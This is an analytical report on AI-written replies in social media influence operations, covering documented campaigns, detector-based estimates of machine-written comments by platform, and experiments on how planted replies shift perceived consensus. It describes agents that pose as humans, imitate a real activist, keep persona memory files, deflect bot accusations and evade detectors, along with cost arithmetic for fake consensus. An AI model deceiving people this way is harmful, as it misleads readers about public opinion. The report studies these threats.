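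### How many people the replies reached

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Category Two covers activity on several platforms that real users don't pick up, and Category Three requires some signs that real users are picking it up. Category Four includes operations that reach the mainstream media. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

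| Operation | Source | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Yard Signs* network | Linvill and Warren | 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts by mid-September 2024; several dozen views for a typical reply |
| Influence-for-hire service, 2025 | Anthropic | engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
| High Five | OpenAI | most comments had no likes, shares or replies, and none had ten; Category Two |
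| Sneer Review | OpenAI | 25,000 likes on two videos and about 10,000 views per main-account tweet, some of it probably fake; low Category Three at most |
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI | fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; low Category Four, because news sites ran some of its articles |
| Tech and Tariffs, a Chinese operation | OpenAI | little or no engagement with most posts; Category One |
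| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels; low Category Three |
| LKM Company | Anthropic | little visible engagement; Category Two |
| Malaysian platform | Anthropic | millions of interactions by its own unverified count; Category Two |
| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | no sign of reaching real people; Category One |

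These numbers are low, but likes are a poor measure of replies that only need to be seen. The *Digital Yard Signs* network received about one like for every 42 posts, but if each post had 40 views, the total would be 5.2 million. Some people must have been counted more than once, and some perhaps scrolled straight past. Even so, the network reached far more people than its average of 24 followers per account would suggest, and most of those followers were probably fake.

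High Five's operators wanted to flood the comment sections of Philippine news outlets, and they generated several hundred comments for one post by ABS-CBN News. These made up a few per cent at most of the about 23,000 comments on the post, though the same number would have dominated a quieter thread.

The quality of the writing also seems to matter less than which account posts it. In an operation called Fish Food, which OpenAI linked to the Russian network Rybar, different accounts posted comments from the same AI-generated batch. Some comments received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI concluded that the likely reason was the popularity of the accounts.

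This evidence is biased because the table can include only operations that someone has caught. AI companies also tend to find operations early, and some of these might otherwise have grown. Still, the fact that failures are so visible doesn't mean that successful operations must exist.

### What general-purpose agents change

Scripted reply bots cope badly with anything unexpected. The accounts in *Digital Yard Signs*, for example, never responded when people replied to them. An operator using a general-purpose agent can describe the goal in plain language and let the model work out the next step, including what to write when a stranger objects.

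The influence-for-hire service of 2025 already worked partly in this way. Candid.Technology reported that its clients wanted to support or undermine European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, and that the service kept a record of each persona's traits and past engagement. When people accused an account of being a bot, the account answered with humour or sarcasm.

A language model doesn't remember one session in the next, so agent software can save notes to a file and add them to later prompts. The notes help an account avoid contradicting itself, since without them it might mention its two children on Monday and say on Friday that it has none. They also let it follow up on earlier conversations, for example by asking how someone's job interview went.

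Anthropic's 2026 report describes the clearest observed case. People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK shared an agent platform built on Claude. Each workspace had long-term memory files containing banned words, approved sources and instructions for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and couldn't confirm how much real engagement the operation's public accounts attracted.

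These conversations took place on Telegram, but the same method would work in public reply sections. An exchange in which an agent sends ten replies to one person would cost about 1.7 cents at the prices assumed earlier, if every message on either side is 80 tokens long and the program resends the whole conversation each time. A scammer or campaigner who once had to pay someone to keep a conversation going could now use an agent to keep one going with everyone who answers.

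None of these investigations describes an agent that ran a reply network entirely by itself. In the MEK-linked operation, a committee approved content and managers reviewed it, and the Kenyan operator had chosen the message before opening the chatbot. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps. On its own, it couldn't manage personas and networks effectively or coordinate the delivery of content. The finished version, with its safety training, refused the tasks from the start.

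That result is for one model, and later ones may need less help. The influence operations in Anthropic's September report all used its less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so agents may be capable of more than investigators have observed so far.

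## How many replies are written by language models

Nobody has measured how many social media replies language models write overall. The published counts mostly cover longer texts on Reddit and LinkedIn, and several combine replies with the posts they answer.

All the counts also rely on detectors that score text, so they estimate how much text language models wrote. Automated accounts could have posted more or less than that.

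### Pangram's browser data

The most useful recent figures come from Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software. In April 2026 it launched a browser extension that labels posts as people scroll, and some users agreed to share their results. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), by Pangram's chief executive, covers 1,002,627 items from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. The extension scored only items longer than 50 words, and Pangram counted each item once.

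Pangram's detector classified 98.1% of roughly 265,000 Reddit replies as human-written, leaving about 5,000 that looked at least partly machine-written. The share that looked machine-written was much higher among top-level posts, at 11.6%. Length doesn't explain the gap, because a top-level post was still about five times as likely to be flagged as AI-generated as a reply of similar length.

On LinkedIn, by contrast, posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but among texts of similar length, comments were slightly more likely to be. The comments' shorter length seems to be the main reason they look more human.

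Spero doesn't give a percentage for LinkedIn comments, but the other figures give a rough minimum. Pangram flagged 13.8% of all items. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62% of the flagged ones, so about 26% of the LinkedIn items were flagged. If posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be flagged, the rate for comments was at least 26% ÷ 1.35, or about 19%.

The 26% used in this calculation cannot be an average of the figures in Pangram's chart, which are 30% for LinkedIn texts of 50 to 250 words and 41% for longer ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Pangram presumably used different definitions or subsets for the 26% than for the chart. Starting from 30% would raise the minimum for comments to 22%, so "at least about a fifth" is reasonable either way.

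Spero reports 10.0% for all X items together, with no separate figure for replies. X limits a standard post to 280 characters, or about 50 words, so most of what Pangram could score there must have come from Premium subscribers, who can write more. The 10% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary replies on X.

Pangram has a commercial interest in these results because alarming numbers help to sell detectors. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram has a partnership with Substack and that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for it in July, the month the figures came out. But a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to announce that Reddit's replies are almost all human, so I see no reason in Pangram's business to distrust that number.

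A bigger worry is that the figures come from people who chose to install an AI detector. Spero told 404 Media that the figures were probably a "lower bound", because these people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text, which would push the figures up.

The extension also captures only what a platform shows its users, so it misses spam that Reddit has already deleted and replies that X has pushed to the bottom of a thread. Its data is fine for estimating what people read, but will underestimate how much operators post.

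### Why other counts differ

GPTZero, a competitor, has a much larger sample. Users of its extension scanned 43 million distinct posts between February and October 2026, according to *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026). From July to October, GPTZero flagged 42% of scanned posts on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

The two companies rank LinkedIn, X and Reddit in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring because they use different detectors and different volunteers. But GPTZero's numbers aren't shares of replies either, because its tool scans both posts and comments, according to its Product Hunt launch page, *AI Vision by GPTZero*.

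On Reddit, the measured share of AI text depends heavily on how many of the sampled items are replies. At Pangram's rates, a sample that is 72% replies would come out at about 4.6% AI, while one that is 20% replies would come out at almost 10%, with no change on Reddit itself. A sample from people who open threads and read the replies will therefore give a lower figure than one from people who only scroll through the front page.

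The difference between the detectors could easily account for the three-percentage-point gap between Pangram's 10% on X in the spring and GPTZero's 13% in the autumn, so these figures don't establish growth either. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, so a fall might even have been expected.

Some figures for LinkedIn are higher still because they cover a narrower group. PPC Land reports that Originality.ai, another detection company, classed 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts from 99 influential profiles as "likely AI" in January. Long posts by influential people are not typical of LinkedIn, and they are even less typical of its comment sections.

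American authors in the LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues had an average AI score of 0.492. This similarly doesn't mean that models wrote 49% of their posts, because moderate editing of many posts could also produce an average near 0.5.

### What the Reddit studies found

*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) is the main source on the earlier history of AI text on Reddit. It covers 51 popular subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) from 2022 to 2024. Of 38.1 million comments, the study kept the 9.0 million that had at least 250 tokens (close to 200 words). It counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, gave at least a 99% probability that it was.

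Most communities had very little machine text by this standard, but a few had noticeable peaks.

| Subreddit | Highest monthly share of comments | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.33% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.28% | September 2023 |

I would be careful with the top row, because the detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and suggested that they came from older text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers were pasting the same phrase repeatedly, which also produces very predictable text. If so, the highest peak in the study is partly made up of false positives.

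The peaks elsewhere are more believable because they came after ChatGPT's release. The overall level is much less certain. Lowering the cutoff from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated share, and neither cutoff is obviously better. The researchers chose 99% to show that some machine text was present, and say they can't tell exactly how much there was.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided choosing a cutoff. They scored 223,775 comments of at least 200 characters from 149 communities, and compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. They wanted to know whether machine-written answers had built up faster in advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting. Their calculation was:

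extra machine-written share = (change in average score in advice communities − change in hobby communities) ÷ (average score of machine replies − average score of human text)

The denominator comes from replies that four language models wrote to 300 posts from before ChatGPT. A detector that consistently scores certain writers too high does so both before and after ChatGPT, so that error cancels out.

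With Fast-DetectGPT, the numerator was −0.065 and the denominator 1.15, which implies that the machine-written share fell by 5.7 percentage points in advice communities relative to hobby ones. A second detector, Binoculars, gave a change of only −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +2.2. Taken together, the results suggest no detectable difference.

The result would still have been zero if the share of machine-written comments had risen by ten points in both kinds of community, so it doesn't show that there were few of them. The average scores offer some indirect evidence against a large rise in machine text that the detectors could recognise. Such a rise should have changed the scores, but comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as comments from 2021–22.

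The detectors couldn't recognise much of the model-written text. For replies by GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.794, but for the other three models it was between 0.552 and 0.664, close to guessing. Binoculars did better, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.698 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four. The study can rule out a large difference in replies that resemble GPT-4o's, but it provides little evidence about replies from the models that operators use now.

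### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector wrongly flags some human replies and misses some machine-written ones. If both error rates are known, it is easy to correct for them. The share that the detector flags consists of the machine replies it catches and the human replies it gets wrong:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

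true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Pangram classified 1.9% of Reddit replies as something other than human-written, but the true share of machine-written replies depends on its error rates. If it catches 90% of machine-written replies and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, the true share is 1.89 ÷ 89.99, or 2.1%. If it wrongly flags 1% of human replies instead, the true share is 0.9 ÷ 89, or 1.0%, and more than half of the flagged replies are mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 1.9%, all the flagged replies could be mistakes.

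The table shows how the answer for Reddit replies depends on both rates.

| Detection rate | False positives 0.01% | False positives 0.5% | False positives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 4.7% |

The 0.01% figure is Pangram's own. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently tested four detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero, on a large collection of human and AI texts. Only Pangram could keep its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% and still detect AI text accurately, and its error rates were close to zero on most of the material. These results support the two left-hand columns.

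The detection rate is harder to estimate. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram also worked on text that had gone through "humanizer" tools, which reword AI writing to hide its origin, so 90% is plausible. But their test is from 2025, and reply software can prompt a newer model to imitate the operator's typos. I think the bottom row is too pessimistic for Pangram, though it might be about right for the free detectors in the Reddit studies.

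False positives matter much less where AI text is common. For the 26% of LinkedIn items that Pangram flagged, raising the false-positive rate from 0.01% to 1% lowers the corrected share only from 28.9% to 28.1%. The detection rate still matters, because if the detector caught only half of the AI text, the true share would be about 52%.

### Short replies are missing

None of these corrections account for replies that a study never scored. The four replies to the baker in the earlier example have fewer than 20 words each, so every study with a minimum length would have excluded them all. A newer Rutgers University study, which asks volunteers to install the Chrome extension *Social AI Feed Detector*, also misses short replies because it collects only posts of at least 250 characters from X and LinkedIn.

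These limits remove most of the replies. Ibrahim and Zaki set one of the lowest limits, at 200 characters, and only 44–47% of comments in advice communities and 27% in hobby communities passed it. La Cava and colleagues kept about 24% of their comments.

Including short replies could raise or lower the estimates. On four of the five platforms Pangram studied, longer texts were more likely to be machine-written, and few people would use a chatbot to write a reply as short as "congrats, well deserved". But automated accounts can post short replies as easily as long ones, and the reply tools on sale mostly produce one or two sentences.

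If 30% of Reddit replies are long enough to score and 1.9% of those are machine-written, the share for all replies depends on the short ones. It is 0.6% if no short replies are machine-written and 7.6% if 10% of them are, and the Pangram data is compatible with both figures.

Researchers could probably narrow the estimate now by counting shorter replies. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up on passages under 50 words, although the other detectors became less reliable. A count of replies between, say, 20 and 50 words would have more errors than existing counts, but it would cover much more of what people post.

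### Why threads on X can look much worse

People who use X a lot often describe a much bigger problem than the 2% figure suggests. Willison and X's head of product have both complained about reply spam, and the July campaign that Montti describes would be hard to explain if users barely noticed the bots.

These reports are consistent with a low average. Operators prefer posts with many readers, so well-known accounts get far more than their share of automated replies. Willison's tweets are an obvious target because he is a widely read writer on AI.

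Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 replies are automated, and operators send them all to the 100 busiest posts, which also receive 5,000 replies from people. The overall share is still 2%, but 29% of the replies on those posts are automated. Since the software often answers within minutes, the first replies that each post's author sees could be almost entirely automated, while most other users would see no automated replies.

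An unknown account can also draw many replies through its choice of words. A decoy account with no famous owner, which Akhtar and colleagues ran in 2024, drew thousands of replies by mentioning things like cryptocurrency wallets.

Counts made by eye may also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that readers are bad at telling AI text from human text. A suspicious user may mistake a dull but sincere stranger for a bot and miss a bot with a better prompt. The reports are good evidence that some threads are full of automated replies, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for X.

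### What can be said about each platform

| Platform | Longer replies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Roughly 1–4% were machine-written in spring 2026, if Pangram's detector catches at least half of them | The share of replies under 50 words |
| LinkedIn | Pangram's detector probably flagged at least a fifth of comments over 50 words | The exact share, since Pangram's published figures don't quite fit together |
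| X | Pangram flagged 10% of items over 50 words, counting posts and replies together | The share of replies of any length |
| Facebook and YouTube | GPTZero flagged 25% and about 5% of what its users scanned | How far those figures apply to comments |

On this evidence, people still write nearly all the longer replies on Reddit, and LinkedIn has a much higher share of AI-written comments. No measurement supports the claim that most replies on X come from bots, or the claim that few do. The LinkedIn figure may include many comments that people wrote with AI assistance, so it isn't a count of bots.

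## How added replies change what readers think others believe

Language models can change how opinion looks in the threads where operators concentrate them, even if they write only a small share of all replies. A political campaign gains if these replies raise perceived consensus, which is a reader's estimate of how many other people hold a view. *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* cites earlier studies in which comments under news articles affected impressions of public opinion more than counts of likes and dislikes did.

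Readers treat replies as a rough poll. If 12 of the 30 people replying to a post support closing a road to cars, a reader may guess that about 40% of the town does. This was never a very good poll, because the people who reply are the ones who care most, and many of them saw the post because they follow its author. But before language model agents, 12 replies from 12 accounts usually meant that 12 people had each decided to say something.

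Automation can make the number of replies differ from the number of people who hold a view, and it can make the replies less independent of each other. If one operator runs 15 accounts, their 15 replies represent one person's view. If a campaign gives 15 real supporters a model-written reply each to post, the count is correct, but the replies aren't independent, because one organiser chose the arguments and the timing, and some of the supporters would otherwise have said nothing. Readers would have trouble telling either case from 15 people who each decided on their own to reply.

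### The arithmetic of added replies

Suppose a share p of n genuine replies supports a view, and an operator adds b more supporting replies. The visible share is then:

visible share = (pn + b) ÷ (n + b)

For the road closure, p is 0.4 and n is 30.

| Replies added | Supporting replies | Visible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| 6 | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| 15 | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| 60 | 72 of 90 | 80% |
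| 150 | 162 of 180 | 90% |

To reach a target share t, the operator needs b = n(t − p) ÷ (1 − t) replies, where n is the number of existing replies and p is the share of them that already support the operator's view. The first few added replies shift the share most. Fifteen turn a minority into a comfortable majority, but reaching 90% takes ten times as many and would probably look suspicious.

The number of fake replies needed to shift the apparent balance of opinion grows in proportion to the number of genuine ones. Raising a view's share of a thread from 40% to 60% always takes half as many fake replies as there are genuine ones, so a news post with 23,000 genuine comments would need 11,500. Local politics and niche products are much easier targets than national news because their threads are shorter.

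Generating 15 replies costs about 1.5 cents at the model prices assumed earlier, while 15 X accounts with Premium subscriptions cost $120 a month. If readers knew that one operator wrote all 15 replies and counted them as one opinion, the visible share would be 13 of 31, or 42%.

Readers can't easily notice the distortion from the numbers alone. Even a random sample of 30 people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the real figure is 40%, so an even split could be chance. Chance errors tend to average out for a reader who looks at several threads, but an operator who adds replies to all of them pushes the reader's estimate in the same direction every time.

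### Four accounts on Moltbook

In an extreme case, four accounts posted 131,399 of 405,707 comments (32.4%) on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). These accounts made up 0.02% of users, and nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp were posted on a single day, February 5.

Li argues that one person controlled all four accounts. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, which makes it less likely that they were separate bots commenting close together only because each was watching for new posts.

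The text of the comments is evidence against a single controller. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's, and the four accounts' comments didn't resemble each other much. Li suggests either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts. The timing seems like better evidence, because one operator could have a language model vary the wording, but unconnected operators would have no reason to keep such a schedule. A single controller is therefore likely, though Li hasn't proved it.

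The 32.4% is a share of the whole forum, and the share in any one discussion could be higher or lower. The four accounts overlapped on only 877 posts, so most threads can't have contained a fake crowd made up of all four. A reader who looked at the names would also have seen the same ones repeatedly. An operator who wanted to imitate public opinion would have spread the comments over thousands of accounts, and Moltbook made that easy. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each.

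### Ranking and planted votes

Few readers look at all 45 replies under a post, so the top few matter most. Suppose an operator adds only three supporting replies to the road thread, and the app shows the top five replies. Support across the whole thread rises from 40% to 45%. If all three additions reach the top five and genuine replies fill the other two places at random, the expected share of support among visible replies is (3 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 5, or 76%. If the platform ranks the three additions below the top five, the expected visible share stays at 40%.

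Ranking can therefore matter more than the number of replies. X's July change to the order of replies should cancel much of the effect of new accounts. On Moltbook, the four accounts mostly picked posts with fewer than ten upvotes and commented far sooner than other users, possibly to get a prominent position.

On sites that sort comments by votes, an operator can also plant votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how much one vote matters. According to MIT News, their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news discussion site similar to Reddit. Comments were randomly assigned to receive one upvote as soon as they appeared, to receive one downvote, or to serve as a control group.

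The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning early ratings influence later ones.

Planted downvotes were much less effective. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to leave the final ratings about the same as in the control group. Users seem to have corrected what they saw as unfair treatment. This evidence suggests that an operator would gain more by upvoting friendly comments than by downvoting hostile ones.

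A single vote also had a large effect on a Reddit post's score four days later, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger tested this by randomly upvoting, downvoting or leaving alone 93,019 posts.

Neither team asked people what they thought others believed. A voter might follow an earlier upvote because it suggests that the comment is good, or because it draws attention to the comment. The experiments show that a small, early intervention can change what later readers see. That is enough to demonstrate the ranking problem, but measuring perceived consensus requires a different kind of experiment.

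### Planted comments and estimates of support

In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) directly measured how comments affect readers' estimates of what other readers believe. In 2014, they showed each of 393 Americans a blog post that either accepted or rejected that humans are warming the climate. Below the post were ten comments from ten invented people, who either all agreed with it or all disagreed. Participants then estimated how many out of every 100 readers supported the post's basic argument.

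| Blog post | All ten comments agree | All ten comments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts human-caused warming | 64.7 | 48.1 |
| Rejects human-caused warming | 63.5 | 47.8 |

The comments shifted the estimate by about 16 points, and it hardly mattered which side the post was on. The effect was stronger among the 183 people who spent a plausible amount of time reading the comments. (Somebody spent 2.5 seconds.)

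Participants did not treat the comments as a representative sample of readers' opinions, though. When support among the visible comments went from 0% to 100%, their estimates of how many readers agreed with the post moved only about a sixth as far. Even when every comment attacked the post, participants thought nearly half of its readers agreed with it. They may have assumed that satisfied readers don't bother to comment.

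If a reader's estimate rises roughly in proportion to the visible share, the 15 replies that turn 40% into 60% in the road thread would raise that estimate by about 3 points. This is only a rough extrapolation, because Lewandowsky and colleagues didn't test mixed threads, and unanimous threads may have a special effect. Still, if it is about right, the operator can change the visible shares in the table a great deal while changing the reader's estimate only a little.

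The three-point change from one thread might add up if a person sees the same apparent majority every day, or the person might get used to it and stop paying attention. The experiment had one post and one set of comments, so it can't show which would happen.

### Forged comments and warnings

Fewer than ten comments may be enough to influence readers. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian astroturfing comments, which make a centrally run campaign look like the independent opinions of many people. According to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, the researchers made up Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 American election and the use of poison gas in Syria. Under each preview they placed two comments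 doubting that Russia, or in the last case the Syrian government, was responsible.

That paper is mainly about participants' own opinions. A related paper by Zerback and Töpfl is about readers' impressions of public opinion. According to its abstract, published by the University of Passau, only a few astroturfing comments can bias those impressions in the campaign's intended direction.

The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning. The first told participants that somebody might try to manipulate them. The second rebutted pro-Russian arguments other than those in the comments, and the third rebutted the exact arguments participants were about to read. Only the third warning worked, and its effect disappeared within two weeks.

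This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect readers with a general notice about bots. A rebuttal can be prepared only if someone knows the argument in advance, and a language model can produce a new argument for every thread. However, campaigns tend to repeat the claims they use most, so rebuttals of those might still be worth preparing.

### Experiments with model-written replies

Very few researchers have tested whether model-written replies change what readers think others believe. In an ideal experiment, researchers would vary the number of model-written replies in a realistic thread and then ask readers how many people they think hold each view. The experiments published in 2025 and 2026 come close to this design in different ways, but they don't settle the main question.

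In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) showed 176 people news stories with three comments by humans. For some participants, they added three comments or replies by GPT-4o that argued against the truth. These participants became worse at telling real news from fake. But Lu and colleagues asked participants whether the stories were true, not what they thought other people believed. The control group also saw three messages instead of six, so three extra comments from misinformed humans might have had the same effect.

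In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 participants read three messages on each of three topics, including weight-loss drugs, and then judged where the general public stood. The study mainly tested whether language models can predict changes in people's beliefs, and the supplement covers the judgements of public opinion only briefly.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a design in which participants occupy positions in a five-by-five grid, read their neighbours' statements and then revise their own, without being told which statements came from an AI. A researcher could adapt this design by varying the number of AI neighbours and adding one question about how many people in the grid agree.

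In the meantime, the older experiments are probably a fair guide. Participants in them responded to fake comments written by researchers and their helpers. Readers who can't tell that a model wrote a reply would probably count it as they would a person's. A language model's main advantage is that it can write such comments for thousands of threads.

### When people who feel outnumbered go quiet

Added replies could also change which genuine replies appear. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority speak less. Their side then looks even smaller, and more of its supporters go quiet. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) points out that people with strong views can go quiet too, because their willingness to speak also depends on whether others seem to agree.

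In the road thread, the operator's 15 replies bring the count to 27 in favour of the closure and 18 against. Suppose six of the 18 opponents decide not to reply the next time the subject comes up. Supporters would then account for 27 of 39 replies, or 69%. If the operator then shuts down every fake account, 12 people remain on each side. Replies from real people have gone from 60% against the closure to evenly split, although nobody has changed their mind.

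A 2019 computer simulation applied this idea to bots. Simulated people in a network became more or less willing to speak depending on the opinions they encountered, until one side dominated. In a highly polarised population, bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to make the side they supported dominant in two out of three cases.

Winning two times in three is only a moderate advantage, since two equally large sides should each win about half the time without any bots. Small pushes matter most near an even split, and the same number of bots would presumably achieve less against a large majority. The bots also keep talking under social pressure that makes the simulated people go quiet.

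The outcome also depended on where the bots were in the network and how densely connected it was. The most central member determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time. An operator with new accounts at the edge of a network would have a harder job than one who controlled a popular account. The simulation is good evidence that a small group could start a spiral under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often real platforms meet them.

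Real people give in to groups. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which a participant judges the length of lines after several actors give the same wrong answer. With five actors in each group, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when the researchers paid for correct answers. On political statements, 38% of answers conformed to the group. But scrolling past replies from 15 strangers is different, because nobody is waiting for an answer, saying nothing is the easiest option, and people often argue for entertainment.

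Online evidence is harder to interpret. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) studies political communities on Reddit by asking members whether they would share or upvote an opinion. Their answers can't show what people would have written if they had spoken up. The paper also notes that earlier researchers found differences between Facebook and Twitter.

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared Twitter users who had interacted with probable bots during Extinction Rebellion's climate protests with similar users who hadn't. After contact with bots, supporters and neutral users became more negative in tone but didn't post less, and by one of the paper's definitions of a bot, supporters posted more. Activists are unusually determined, though, and someone only mildly interested might well have left.

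### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning about fabricated consensus is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. Its 22 authors include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Filippo Menczer, who helped uncover the fox8 botnet. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared aim while varying what they post. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms.

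Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. A swarm of agents could plant the same idea in many separate communities, in language that suits each one. Someone who saw it among both gardeners and gamers, or among both left-wing and right-wing accounts, would take it as a sign of broad agreement. Agreement between groups that normally disagree is much more convincing than 15 similar replies under one post.

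They also argue that swarms would damage collective judgement. A crowd's estimate can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if its members err independently, so that their errors partly cancel out. A thousand replies from one swarm share the same errors but look like a thousand separate judgements. If real people then repeat the idea, removing the fake accounts no longer removes the apparent consensus.

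Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and acknowledge some contrary evidence. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence American voters on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the cost and speed of human labour limited the agency, and that AI could remove these limits.

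Cheaper labour lets an operator post more, but this answers only part of the objection. The agency's posts reached a narrow audience, and more posts might just reach the same people more often. Replies could widen the audience because people who don't follow the account also see them. Swarms that learn which communities respond might also spread more widely, though nobody has yet measured this. In the real operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, people still chose the messages and managed much of the work.

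*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes the opposing case, though it doesn't directly respond to the swarms paper. It expects most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI-generated material becomes common, and it considers lasting changes in public opinion difficult to achieve at scale. These are good reasons to doubt that a swarm could decide an election, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could change what people think others believe, because a person may change their guess about their neighbours' views without reconsidering their own. However, people who don't read political threads won't see the fake consensus in them.

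### Low views, sceptical readers and rival campaigns

Low reach is the best reason to expect small effects. A typical reply from the *Digital Yard Signs* network had several dozen views, too few to do much to change what people across a country think others believe. The effect could be larger in a small town's discussion group, where a few dozen people may be most of those who care about a local issue such as a road.

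Bots might also influence people through intermediaries. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs used a simulation to examine why automated accounts might spread falsehoods despite having little contact with humans. They found that weak influence could help a bot. An account with strong influence may drive a follower away from their friends, who then stop listening to the follower, whereas a weaker one leaves those friendships intact, so the idea can spread through them. This mechanism is possible, but a low view count does not prove that it is happening.

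An automated reply can also attract genuine ones. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes an AI commenter on the Chinese platform Weibo whose comments led to more human discussion under a post, often between the humans themselves. This would raise n as well as b in the formula for visible share. The new human replies would dilute the operator's replies if the newcomers have the same opinions as everyone else, but reinforce them if the newcomers copy what they see.

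Lewandowsky and colleagues' results suggest that readers already heavily discount what they see. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* finds that people also consider speaking order and social status when they judge whether later speakers are just following an earlier one. But to do this they need to know who spoke first and who has influence over whom, and a fake crowd hides this information.

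People are also better at discounting automated replies when they recognise them as automated. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged descriptions in pairs over 40 rounds. Participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. That is unfortunate, because readers most need to be sceptical in threads full of automated accounts.

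Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested openly labelled bots on Reddit. They selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of the people who wrote them a small award, from an account that looked either human or like a bot. People were more likely to thank the human. Neither account's awards made people post more, and those who got a bot's award for winning a "lottery" posted slightly less, although that result might not hold after correcting for the number of comparisons. The findings are reassuring about simple, labelled bots, but they are much weaker evidence about accounts that hold a conversation while pretending to be human.

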